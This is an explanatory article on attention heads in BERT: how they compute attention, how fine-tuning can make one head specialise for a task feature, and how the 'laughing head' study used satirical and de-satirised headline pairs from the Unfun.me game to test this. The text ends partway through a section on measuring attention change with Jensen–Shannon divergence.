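# Attention heads that specialise for one task signal in fine-tuned BERT, and how to confirm that a head is not a fluke

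## Background: attention heads, BERT and fine-tuning

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in that sentence. A small classifier on top can then use these numbers to sort texts, for example into favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Inside BERT, attention heads set how much each word draws on every other word. The common version of the model has 144 of them. Researchers inspect these heads to learn how the model does its task, and occasionally one head seems to respond to exactly what the task is about. *Laughing Heads* (2021), a study of humour, nicknamed one such head the "laughing head" because it attends to the word that makes a satirical headline funny. It is hard to tell from a picture of a head's attention whether the head is a real specialist or an accident, and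 even trying requires some idea of what the picture shows.

### Tokens, layers and heads

BERT works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, while a rare word may be split into two or three pieces. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that about 8% of the words in their data were split. To measure attention between whole words, they added up the attention going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the attention coming from them, so that the attention from each word still summed to 1.

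BERT adds two kinds of special token to every input. [CLS] comes first, and a classifier uses the model's final numbers for it as a summary of the whole text when picking a label. [SEP] marks the end of a text, and also the boundary between two texts when the input is a pair. A headline of nine unsplit words therefore becomes eleven tokens.

Each token enters BERT as a vector (a list of numbers) that combines the token's identity, its position and which of the two texts it belongs to. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions in parallel, and then a small network processes each position separately. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) mainly reports on two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each (144 heads in total), vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable weights. BERT-large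 has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million weights.

A head's label gives its layer and then its position in that layer, both counted from one here, so head 10-6, the laughing head, is the sixth head of layer 10. Some papers count from zero. In the diagrams in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020), for example, the first layer is labelled 0. Comparing heads across studies therefore requires first checking how each study numbers them.

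### What one head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attention head design used in BERT, along with the transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes these as three roles that a token plays. The query represents the token when the head is computing that token's output, and the key represents it when it is compared with another token's query. The value is what the token contributes to that other token's output, and it gets more weight when the key and query match closely.

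Write q_i for the query of token i, and k_j and v_j for the key and value of token j. The head first computes a score for each pair of tokens:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

The dot product q_i · k_j multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way. The symbol d_k is the length of these vectors, 64 in BERT-base (768 divided among 12 heads). A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all n tokens:

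a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

This a_ij is the attention weight, the share that token i gives to token j. It lies between 0 and 1, and the shares given by any one token sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its share:

o_i = a_i1 v_1 + … + a_in v_n

Dividing by √d_k helps training. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent random draws with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so when d_k is 64 its typical size is about 8. Scores that large would push softmax towards giving one token nearly all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes learning very slow. Clark and colleagues leave the divisor out of their formula, but the idea is the same.

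Take an invented input of three tokens, "mayor bites dog", leaving out [CLS] and [SEP], and an invented head whose queries and keys have four numbers each, so that √d_k is 2. Let the query of "bites" be (0, 2, 2, 0), and let the keys be (1, 0, 0, 1) for "mayor", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "bites" and (1, 1, 1, 0) for "dog". The dot products are 0, 2 and 4. Halving them gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. So "bites" gives two thirds of its attention to "dog". (Without the halving, it would have given 0.87.)

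Now let the values be (10, 0) for "mayor", (0, 10) for "bites" and (10, 10) for "dog". The output for "bites" is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.67 × (10, 10), or about (7.6, 9.1). Most of that comes from "dog". If the value of "dog" were (0, 0), its attention weight would still be 0.67, because values aren't used to compute the weights, but "dog" would contribute nothing to the output. A token's contribution therefore depends on its value as well as its attention weight.

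The twelve heads of a layer do this at once, each with its own matrices. Prasanna and colleagues write the layer's attention output as the sum of twelve contributions, one per head. Because the matrices differ, the heads can learn to do different things, and Vaswani and colleagues observed that the heads in their model clearly did. BERT lets every token draw on tokens both before and after it, unlike models that generate text from left to right, so "bites" can use "dog" even though "dog" comes later.

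### Reading an attention map

The shares of one head on one input form a square table, which researchers usually print as a grid of darker and lighter cells and call an attention map. With two more invented queries, (2, 0, 2, 0) for "mayor" and (2, 2, 0, 0) for "dog", the example head yields this one:

| Attention from | to "mayor" | to "bites" | to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mayor" | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
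| "bites" | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| "dog" | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Column average | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Each row shows how one token's attention is distributed, and sums to 1. The attention a token receives is the average of its column, which holds the weights that all tokens give it. For "dog", this is 0.64. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) use the same measure in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, summing the column and dividing by the length of the input. The averages across a map always sum to 1, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give every token 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. That is 0.33 here and 0.09 for the nine-word headline with its two special tokens. Because this even share depends on L, an attention figure is hard to interpret without the length of the input.

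On a printed map, the "dog" column would appear as a dark vertical stripe. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's maps into five types: vertical stripes, diagonals (each token attends to its neighbour), mixtures of stripes and diagonals, blocks (tokens attend within their own sentence when the input is a pair), and irregular maps with no fixed shape. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. They considered the irregular maps the most likely to come from linguistically meaningful heads. These made up between 32% and 61% of maps, depending on the task, and they stress that this is only an upper bound on the share that might be informative.

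The researchers had expected some of the vertical stripes to fall on meaningful words, but almost all of them fell on [CLS] and [SEP]. Clark and colleagues saw the same thing in BERT before any fine-tuning. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Their inputs had about 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given the two occurrences of [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention between them. They suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and when the current token is not a noun, it mostly attends to [SEP]. They also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would alter the model's predictions. From layer 5 upwards, changing attention to [SEP] had very little effect, which fits the idea that attending there amounts to doing nothing.

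A specialised head may track its feature quite reliably and still give most of its attention to [SEP]. The share left for real words can therefore be small, and it can vary between sentences for reasons that have little to do with those words.

Attention maps also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. By layer 10, nine earlier layers have mixed information between positions, so the vector at the position of "dog" also holds information about "mayor" and "bites". *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) compares ordinary attention maps with maps of how much each original input token contributed to a head's result. The vertical and diagonal patterns fade in the contribution maps, where tokens near the current position tend to matter most, whatever the attention map looks like. A dark cell in a deep layer therefore shows only that the head draws on a position. It is a further inference, though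 often a reasonable one, that the head draws on the word at that position.

Each sentence produces 144 maps, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually condense them. They pick a kind of token, compute the attention it receives from each head, average over many sentences and show the results as a grid with 12 rows for the layers and 12 columns for the heads. A candidate specialist normally first appears in this grid as a single dark cell among pale ones.

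### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT gets its weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. In the main exercise, filling in blanks, the training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and adjusted the model's weights so that it better predicted the originals from the words on both sides. In a second exercise, the model received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source, which was true half the time. It made this prediction from the vector of the [CLS] token, which is how that token first came to serve as a summary.

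Fine-tuning, the second stage, is further training on labelled examples of one task. The researcher adds a new classifier that takes the final [CLS] vector as input. The classifier is a matrix of 768 weights per label, or 1,536 weights for two labels such as funny and serious. Multiplying the vector by this matrix gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training compares these with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Devlin and colleagues adjust all 110 million weights of BERT-base, including those that produce every head's queries and keys. However, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Masked Language Models* that reasonable accuracy typically requires only minimal changes to the pretrained weights, often limited to the last few layers.

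Each label applies to a whole text, so a headline may be labelled as funny without any mark on the word that makes it funny. If a head attends to that word after fine-tuning, it does so only because this helped the model predict the labels correctly, because the head already tended to do so after pre-training, or by chance.

Fine-tuning results vary by chance with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Even when runs start from the same pre-trained weights, the seed changes the new classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only these two things. On a task with 67,000 training examples, accuracy hardly moved (a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points). On one with 2,500 examples,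 the standard deviation was about 7 points, partly because some runs failed outright and did little better than always guessing the most common label. The classifier's starting weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation.

These figures may not hold for BERT-base, since Devlin and colleagues singled out the large model as sometimes unstable on small datasets. They are also based on scores, which don't directly show what individual heads do. But if the seed alone can determine whether a model learns its task, it would be rash to assume that each of the 144 heads does the same job across seeds.

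### A dark cell in the grid

Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT-base on a task and plots the attention of its 144 heads in a grid. One head attends strongly to the word that matters for the task, such as the insult in an abusive message or the word that makes a headline funny, even though the training labels did not mark that word. What must they check before concluding that the head has specialised in such words?

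The grid shows only that one head gave a certain kind of token more attention than the other heads did, averaged over the chosen sentences. The cell could be dark because the head tends to attend to the last word in a sentence, which is often the right one. It could also have been just as dark before fine-tuning. One of the 144 heads must have the highest score, and with another seed it might be a different head, or no head might stand out. Even if a head always attends to the right word, the classifier may not use the information that head passes on.

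## How fine-tuning can turn one head toward one feature

### What counts as specialisation

A head specialises in a feature if its attention follows that feature and behaves differently where the feature is absent. For example, a head might attend strongly to the funny word in satirical headlines. If it attends just as strongly to the ordinary word in the same place in a serious headline, it does not specialise in funny words. Evidence that fine-tuning caused the specialisation must also show that the same head was less specialised, or not specialised at all, before fine-tuning.

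To measure how strongly a head favours a feature, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, choose the set of tokens that the head should attend to if it has a given role. They divide its average attention weight on those tokens by its average weight on all tokens. The average over all L tokens is always 1/L, so the score is simply

score = L × (average weight on the chosen tokens)

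A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. In an 11-token headline, a head that gives the funny word 0.30 of its attention scores 3.3. The same 0.30 would score 6.6 in a 22-token text.

Pande and colleagues computed this score on 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks. Unusually high scores on some inputs could inflate a head's average, so they assigned a head a role only if a statistical test showed that its mean score was above 3. That threshold is partly arbitrary, since it is just the first whole number above 2.8, the average of all their scores. A high score shows only that the head favours the chosen tokens, and several ordinary kinds of head can score highly on a task feature without having specialised in it.

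Some heads attend to a position, such as the next token or the end of the sentence, and will score highly on any feature that tends to occur there. Position and grammar are hard to separate in English because related words are usually close together. Of the heads that Pande and colleagues classed as syntactic (attending to a subject, object or modifier), between 42% and 89%, depending on the task, also favoured nearby tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, and found that their candidates had diagonal attention maps, which show attention to neighbouring tokens. A head that specialises in a feature should keep attending to it when it moves to another position.

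Other heads attend mostly to [SEP]. On average, about 73% of the heads in the four models of Pande and colleagues favoured [SEP] or [CLS], and in the last three layers this was often the only role they found. Such a head can look like a specialist because its attention shares must sum to 1. If its attention to [SEP] drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the attention left for all the other tokens doubles, and the funny word may gain simply as one of them. To count as a specialist, the head must give the funny word a larger gain than the other words in the sentence.

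A head may also have followed a grammatical relation since pre-training, such as the one described earlier between direct objects and their verbs. If the funny word is often a direct object, that head will often attend to it without having learned anything about humour. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in BERT before fine-tuning that seemed to follow a relation of meaning, linking a word that describes a situation to its participants (for example, "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated"). They used 473 short sentences and left out those where the linked words were adjacent, so that heads attending to neighbours would not score. Both heads scored above the 99th percentile, but one or two heads out of 144 always will. Comparing a head before and after fine-tuning shows whether its behaviour is new.

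### How the loss changes attention

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For each weight, the training program computes how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly (the gradient), then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives what this does to a single attention head. The derivation needs only the formulas for a_ij and o_i given earlier.

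Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to o_i, the head's output for token i. This vector points in the direction in which moving o_i would raise the loss fastest. Since o_i is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their shares, raising a_ij on its own would change the loss at a rate of g_i · v_j. But the shares must sum to 1. Raising the score s_ij therefore increases a_ij at a rate of a_ij(1 − a_ij) and reduces every other share a_ik at a rate of a_ij a_ik. Adding up these effects gives

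∂loss/∂s_ij = a_ij [g_i · v_j − (a_i1 g_i · v_1 + … + a_in g_i · v_n)]

The part in round brackets is g_i · o_i, so

∂loss/∂s_ij = a_ij g_i · (v_j − o_i)

The difference v_j − o_i is the direction in which the output moves when the head attends more to token j. If moving that way lowers the loss, the dot product is negative and gradient descent raises the score, whereas if it increases the loss, the score falls. Attention therefore shifts toward tokens whose value vectors lower the loss more than the head's current mixture does.

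In the "mayor bites dog" example, the output for "bites" was (7.6, 9.1), with attention shares of 0.09 for "mayor", 0.24 for "bites" and 0.67 for "dog". If raising the second number of this output would lower the loss, so that g is (0, −1), the gradients for the three scores are 0.82, −0.22 and −0.60. The value vectors of "bites" and "dog" both have 10 as their second number, so extra attention to either would be equally useful. But the score of "dog" rises almost three times as fast, because "dog" already has almost three times the attention. After one step of size 1 (far larger than in practice), the share of "dog" is 0.78 and that of "bites" has dropped to 0.20, even though the score of "bites" rose.

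So a token's attention score changes faster when the token already has some attention, but only up to a point. As a_ij approaches 1, the output o_i is already mostly v_j, so v_j − o_i shrinks. The speed is therefore proportional to a_ij(1 − a_ij), which peaks when a_ij is one half. This factor is about 0.08 for a token with an even share of 0.09, and about 80 times smaller for a token with a share of 0.001. Other things being equal, a head that already gives the right word some attention after pre-training can turn towards it much faster than a head that gives it almost none.

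Gradient descent also changes the value vectors, moving each v_j against the gradients g_i of all the tokens that attend to it, weighted by a_ij. This makes v_j more useful to the tokens that attend to it most, so their attention to it grows, and with it their influence over v_j. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this feedback loop produces specialisation. When they simulated a single head on five tokens, attention concentrated on a few positions within about 100 steps. However, the inputs and labels were random, so there was no meaningful feature to find. Sharper attention after training therefore does not by itself show that a head has found one.

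The formula for the scores holds for any softmax head, including BERT's, but the account of how attention then develops covers only one head in one layer under plain gradient descent. BERT fine-tuning normally uses Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and this may change which tokens gain attention fastest. All of a head's scores come from the same query and key matrices, so a change that helps with one headline also affects the head's attention in every other.

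### From a sentence label to a single word

The formula does not require a label on the word. The classifier makes one prediction per headline from the final [CLS] vector, and training works backwards from the error to find g_i for every head. In layer 12, only the output for [CLS] can affect the prediction, so g_i is zero for every other token. In layer 10, the outputs at all positions can reach [CLS] through the last two layers, so the laughing head can get a training signal from every token in the headline.

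When the model cannot yet classify a funny headline with confidence, the loss falls if the head's output moves in the direction that later layers use as evidence of a joke. Training therefore increases attention to tokens whose value vectors lie further in that direction. In a serious headline, it decreases attention to those tokens. Over many examples, these changes largely cancel out for a word like "the", which appears in both kinds of headline, but add up for out-of-place words, which appear mostly in funny headlines.

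Attention can move to the funny word only if later layers already treat it as evidence, but those layers can learn to do so only if information about the word reaches them. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) prove that training can overcome this apparent circularity in a simplified model. Their data are sequences of random vectors, with one label per sequence. In positive examples, a fixed signal vector is added to a few tokens at varying positions. The model has one query vector, which it compares directly with the tokens, and a readout vector that turns the attention-weighted average of the tokens into a prediction.

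The query and readout vectors both start at zero, so attention is even at first. In the first training step, the readout turns partly towards the signal, because the averages of positive examples contain a diluted trace of it. The query does not move in this step, because the head's output has no effect on the prediction while the readout is zero. In the second step, the readout makes tokens with the signal slightly more useful than the rest, so the query also turns towards the signal. From then on, attention can pick out the tokens that carry it. The proof applies when the vectors are very long and the number of examples grows in proportion to their length.

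With enough examples, the query lines up almost perfectly with the signal, but it may point in the opposite direction, depending on the balance of labels and the step sizes. The head then attends away from the tokens that matter. Training on sentence labels can therefore teach a head which tokens to attend to, but it doesn't always do so, even in this simple setting.

Barnfield and colleagues also show why finding the right tokens helps. If the model simply averages all L tokens, the signal strength needed for perfect classification grows with √L. With attention and ideal weights, strength growing with √(log L) is enough. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies √L by 10 but √(log L) by only about 1.4. Headlines are short, so singling out one word probably helps less with them.

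The biggest difference between the proof and humour detection is that the proof's signal vector is always the same. Funny words vary from headline to headline, and each is funny only in its context. A head in BERT could find them in this way only if earlier layers gave their vectors something in common, perhaps a sign that the word does not fit. The nine layers before layer 10 could do this, but the proof does not show that they do. Another difference is that BERT's new classifier starts with random weights rather than zeros, so the first training updates to attention are partly random.

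### When several heads divide the work

BERT's heads all learn from the same error. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study when heads trained this way learn to do different things. They use a "single-location" model, in which each sequence has one relevant token at a random position and the rest are noise. The model must output the relevant token, which carries a mixture of a few fixed directions in proportions that can vary between sequences. Each head scores tokens with a single vector, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

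Training provably has two phases when the average signal is not zero. The heads first move together towards the average signal and stay nearly identical, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to D, the length of the token vectors. They separate only later, after on the order of D log D examples. In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the average direction at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10.

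The heads stay alike for so long because heads with the same weights receive the same gradient. Only small differences, from the random starting weights or from the examples drawn during training, can separate them. The proof also requires the signal to vary between sequences in some direction other than its average. If every relevant token carried the same signal, the heads would have no distinct parts of it to specialise in. The proof assumes that the average signal and the starting weights are small, although the simulations show the same behaviour with larger values.

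Once the heads separate, they learn the directions in order, starting with the one that varies most. Sagitova and colleagues prove this for the start of the process and rely on numerical results and informal arguments for the rest. With two directions, softmax heads learn the four combinations (both positive, both negative, and the two with opposite signs) rather than one direction each. In a test on images of handwritten digits, each softmax head learned a blend of several digits. Heads learned distinct digits when the researchers replaced softmax with a version that normalises attention across all heads together.

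By this account, it would be somewhat surprising for a softmax head to respond to only one nameable feature. A head that attends to funny words, for example, might also respond to rare words or names. A softmax head's attention weights must also sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute adds noise. In BERT, such a head may be able to avoid this by attending to [SEP], if that amounts to doing nothing.

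The theory applies only loosely to fine-tuning. Its model has one layer and starts from random weights, while BERT's heads already differ after pre-training. Its training target is also the relevant token itself, which is far more informative than a label of funny or serious. The point most likely to carry over is that starting differences affect which head learns what. The differences left by pre-training are the same in every run, so the same head might learn the feature each time. But if several heads are about equally well placed to learn it, the random choices in a run might determine which one does.

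### Where fine-tuning changes attention

Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each head, they flattened the two maps into vectors, measured their cosine similarity, and averaged it over up to 1,000 examples. The last two layers changed most on every task except the one about duplicate questions.

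They concluded that these layers hold the task-specific features behind the gain from fine-tuning, which averaged 35.9 points. But some of the gain may come from training the classifier, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49% on the two-label sentiment task, about what guessing would give.

They then looked for heads that had come to favour nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or a set of 17 negation words such as "not" and "never". For each head, they compared the attention these words received before and after fine-tuning. In some heads, attention to nouns and direct objects rose on three of the tasks, and attention to negation words rose on a question-answering task. But these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. Even when they looked only at attention from [CLS] in the final layer, which feeds the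 classifier directly, the most attended token was [SEP] on most tasks and punctuation on the others.

A head that follows the funny word in a headline is unexpected given the earlier result, but doesn't contradict it. Nouns and verbs are broad categories, and no GLUE task depends on whether a sentence contains a noun. Comparing their weights with those on [SEP] could also miss a specialised head, since even such a head may give [SEP] most of its attention. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time, they noticed that two heads important for comparing sentences, 4-1 and 2-12, gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. Both heads are far from the last layers. Researchers may therefore find heads that follow something useful for a task more easily when they look for a feature specific to that task.

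Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in BERT-large. On three tasks, they measured the distance between each token's attention distributions before and after fine-tuning. Attention changed drastically in the last layers but little in the lower and middle ones. They also restored one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning. Restoring any layer up to about layer 10 of 24 had little effect on the model's final vectors.

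They then fine-tuned two models on each task with different seeds. On the two larger datasets, the two models' attention was much the same in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. On the smallest, it began to diverge at about the ninth layer. So attention varies most between runs in the layers where fine-tuning changes it most, which are also where one would expect a new specialist to appear. In *Laughing Heads*, too, the change in attention grew with depth, with a jump at layer 10, where the laughing head is.

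Part of this late change may be the shift that Pande and colleagues found in the last four layers, where attention to [SEP] fell during fine-tuning while attention to [CLS] stayed about the same. Attention to tokens in the same sentence generally rose, without favouring any particular grammatical relation. This fits the idea that heads with no function before fine-tuning can gain one that serves the task. But it also means that many words can gain attention at once, so a rise for the funny word is, by itself, weak evidence that a head has specialised.

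More recent evidence of task-specific heads comes from larger models. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B on different skills. For maths, coding and precise instruction following, they estimated how much each weight's change mattered to the loss, kept the top 40% of changes and undid the rest. The models retained their skills. They then compared which changes they had kept in each model.

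In layers 17 to 31, the later half of the network, the changes to the value and output matrices fell into distinct regions. The three models largely shared some regions but had almost no overlap in others. Since each head has its own block of columns in the output matrix, Mahdavinia and colleagues take this pattern as strong evidence that task-specific heads form alongside general-purpose ones. The evidence is indirect because it comes from visual patterns in weight changes, and they did not examine what any of these heads attend to.

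A head can also specialise by changing what it passes on, without changing where it attends. In the maths model, the researchers undid 99% of the changes to the query matrix in the first layer, but only 18% of those to the value matrix in the fifth. In two of the last layers, they completely undid the changes to more than 85% of the rows of the query matrix. Since the model kept its maths skills, many of fine-tuning's changes to the weights that determine where heads attend may hardly matter for the task, even in late layers.

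## Comparing a head's attention on funny and serious versions of a sentence

A specialised head should behave differently when its feature is absent. To test this, researchers need sentences that lack the feature but otherwise closely resemble sentences that have it, and these rarely occur naturally. For humour, players of the online game Unfun.me have written thousands of them. *Laughing Heads* uses these sentences both to fine-tune BERT and to examine its heads afterwards.

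### Headlines with the joke removed

West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, describe the game. A player receives a headline from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, and tries to turn it into one that a serious newspaper could have printed, changing as few words as possible. Four of the resulting pairs are:

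| Satirical headline | Serious version |
|---|---|
| City opens new art jail | City opens new art museum |
| BP ready to resume oil spilling | BP ready to resume oil drilling |
| Tiger Woods announces return to sex | Tiger Woods announces return to golf |
| General Motors reports record sales of new disposable car | General Motors reports record sales of new car |

In the first pair, "jail" is the modified token and "museum" is the replacement token. In the last pair, the player deleted "disposable", so there is no replacement token.

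The game asks people to remove jokes because adding them is much harder. Even *The Onion* accepts fewer than 3% of the headlines its writers propose. The words a player changes also show where the joke was.

Other players then rate how likely the edited headline is to come from a serious outlet, from 0 to 100%. The reward for the player who edited it is

reward = √(r × s)

where r is the average rating and s is the similarity to the original. To get s, the game counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced, divides by the length of the longer headline, and subtracts the result from 1. For "City opens new art museum", s is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If two raters put the chance that it is real at 90% and 70% (invented figures), r is also 0.8, and the player earns 0.8 of the maximum. Because the formula multiplies r by s, a player earns nothing for a convincing headline that has no words in common with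 the original, and little for a tiny edit that leaves the joke intact.

West and Horvitz first analysed 2,801 pairs of headlines. The two headlines differed by one edit in 33% of pairs and by at most two in 57%. Where raters agreed that the edited headline was serious, 61% of the edits were replacements, 34% deletions and 5% insertions.

When players replaced just one phrase, it was a noun phrase 89% of the time, although noun phrases made up only 59% of all phrases in the headlines. Players also changed the last phrase disproportionately often, whatever the length of the headline. West and Horvitz call this ending a "micro-punchline". A head that merely attends most to the end of a text would therefore often attend to the funny word.

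Most of the modified words are not funny in themselves. One player made "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" serious by changing "God" to "Bob Dylan". The joke treats any unpredictable behaviour by God as a sign of illness, which it could be only in a human. West and Horvitz sorted 254 pairs by the kind of contrast between the original phrase and its replacement. In 68% of the pairs, the contrast was between high and low stature, as with God and a human. Only 7% contrasted something obscene with something that was not. A head that recognised only a fixed list of rude or silly words would therefore miss most of the modified words.

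The "serious" label is not always accurate. Of the 1,806 edited headlines with at least two ratings, a majority of raters judged 36% serious and 32% still satirical, and raters were evenly split on the rest. Raters were also unsure about real news, with a majority judging only 57% of genuine serious headlines to be serious. Some headlines labelled serious are therefore still funny, which will make any comparison between the funny and serious versions less clear.

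West and Horvitz later published larger collections of the game's data, and *Laughing Heads* uses an extended set of 23,113 pairs. The researchers split it at random into 18,832 pairs for training, 2,414 for validation (checking progress during development) and 1,867 for testing. They also set aside a high-quality test set of 754 pairs in which every rater gave the serious version the top score. In the first release, players wrote an average of 2.4 serious versions of each satirical headline. Unless the random split kept all the pairs for each satirical headline together, some satirical headlines in the test set also appeared in training, which would make the test a little easier than it appears.

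### What near-identical pairs prevent

Earlier humour datasets usually took jokes from one source and serious sentences from another. For example, one matched 16,000 one-line jokes with 16,000 news headlines. A model can do well on such data by learning to recognise headlines, without learning anything about humour.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, show how badly this can mislead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pre-training, to detect puns. Its F1 score (which combines how many puns it found with how often it was right when it reported one) was 92.5% on test sentences from the same collection as the training data, but 65.7% on a set of other puns and copies of them with one word replaced to ruin the pun. The original collection contained many stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Of the 173 test sentences with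 such a pattern, 171 were puns, so the pattern alone was almost enough to identify a pun.

Pairs from Unfun.me also make better training data. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), Horvitz, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on headlines from *The Onion* together with either unrelated news headlines or the serious versions that players had written. They tested both on headlines from the game that players had rated highly. RoBERTa's score rose from 64.1% with unrelated news to 72.7% with the players' versions, and the larger Mistral 7B's rose from 66.3% to 80.3%.

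The pairs are also useful for studying attention. If a head attends to "jail" in one headline but not to "museum" in the other, neither position nor word class can explain the difference, because both words are nouns in the same position and all the other words are identical.

### One model for single headlines, one for pairs

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base in two ways. For the single-sentence model, BERT-1S, they ignored the pairing and used each headline as a separate training example, labelled funny or serious.

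The paired model, BERT-PS, received the two headlines of each pair in random order and had to predict whether the first was the funny one. BERT processed each headline separately with the same weights, and a classifier then received both resulting vectors side by side, an arrangement called a Siamese network. Because the headlines were combined only in the classifier, no head could attend from one to the other. In both models, a head's attention map therefore covers a single headline.

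Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on either task. On the full test set, *Laughing Heads* reports these results:

| Model | Single headline | Pair of headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Network with BERT's design but no pre-training | .522 | .611 |
| GPT-2, using only how probable a headline is | .526 | .704 |
| BERT with frozen weights | .536 | .689 |
| BERT after fine-tuning | .645 | .766 |

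In the frozen models, the researchers trained only the new classifier and left BERT as it was after pre-training. Both versions therefore have a trained classifier, unlike in the earlier comparison on GLUE, so the rise from .536 to .645 must come from changes inside BERT. If a head in BERT-1S has learned to find jokes, it could help explain this gain.

The gain is modest. BERT-1S still mislabels more than a third of headlines, so what its heads have learned about humour must be incomplete or poorly used. Accuracy on the high-quality pairs was about the same (.641), which suggests that badly edited headlines are not the main cause. Detecting satire from one sentence remains hard for much newer models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 score of 77.5% on Romanian news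 sentences mixed with other languages.

The results for GPT-2, an older text generator from OpenAI, help explain why jokes are so much easier to identify in pairs of headlines than in single ones. GPT-2 assigns a probability to any sentence, and the researchers used it to identify jokes, assuming that jokes are less probable than serious statements. This hardly worked for single headlines, presumably because the probability also depends on a headline's length and on how common its names and topic are. The two headlines in a pair are largely alike in these respects, so much of the difference in their probabilities comes from the edit. Choosing the less probable headline as the joke was right 70% of the time.

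The same contrast is even stronger for obscene jokes. Among the test pairs that two trained annotators had sorted by type, BERT-PS was right on 98.9% of those with an obscene and an inoffensive version. BERT-1S was right on only 58.2% of such headlines. A model given both "sex" and "golf" can pick the ruder headline, but a headline about sex on its own may well be real news.

Both fine-tuned models also did better when the two headlines differed more, which is odd for BERT-1S because it received only one headline at a time. *Laughing Heads* suggests that jokes may be easier to recognise when people cannot remove them with a small edit. If so, headlines that need only one word changed to become serious, which provide the most precise test of a head, are among the harder ones for the model.

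### Measuring how much attention changes

To find out where fine-tuning had altered BERT, the researchers needed a number for the difference between two sets of attention weights. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of shares that each sum to 1. Call the lists P and Q, and let M be their average, entry by entry. The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_j ln(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ q_j ln(q_j / m_j)

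where the sums run over all tokens j. It is 0 when the lists are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they have no overlap, so that every token with a share in one list has none in the other. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is called a nat.

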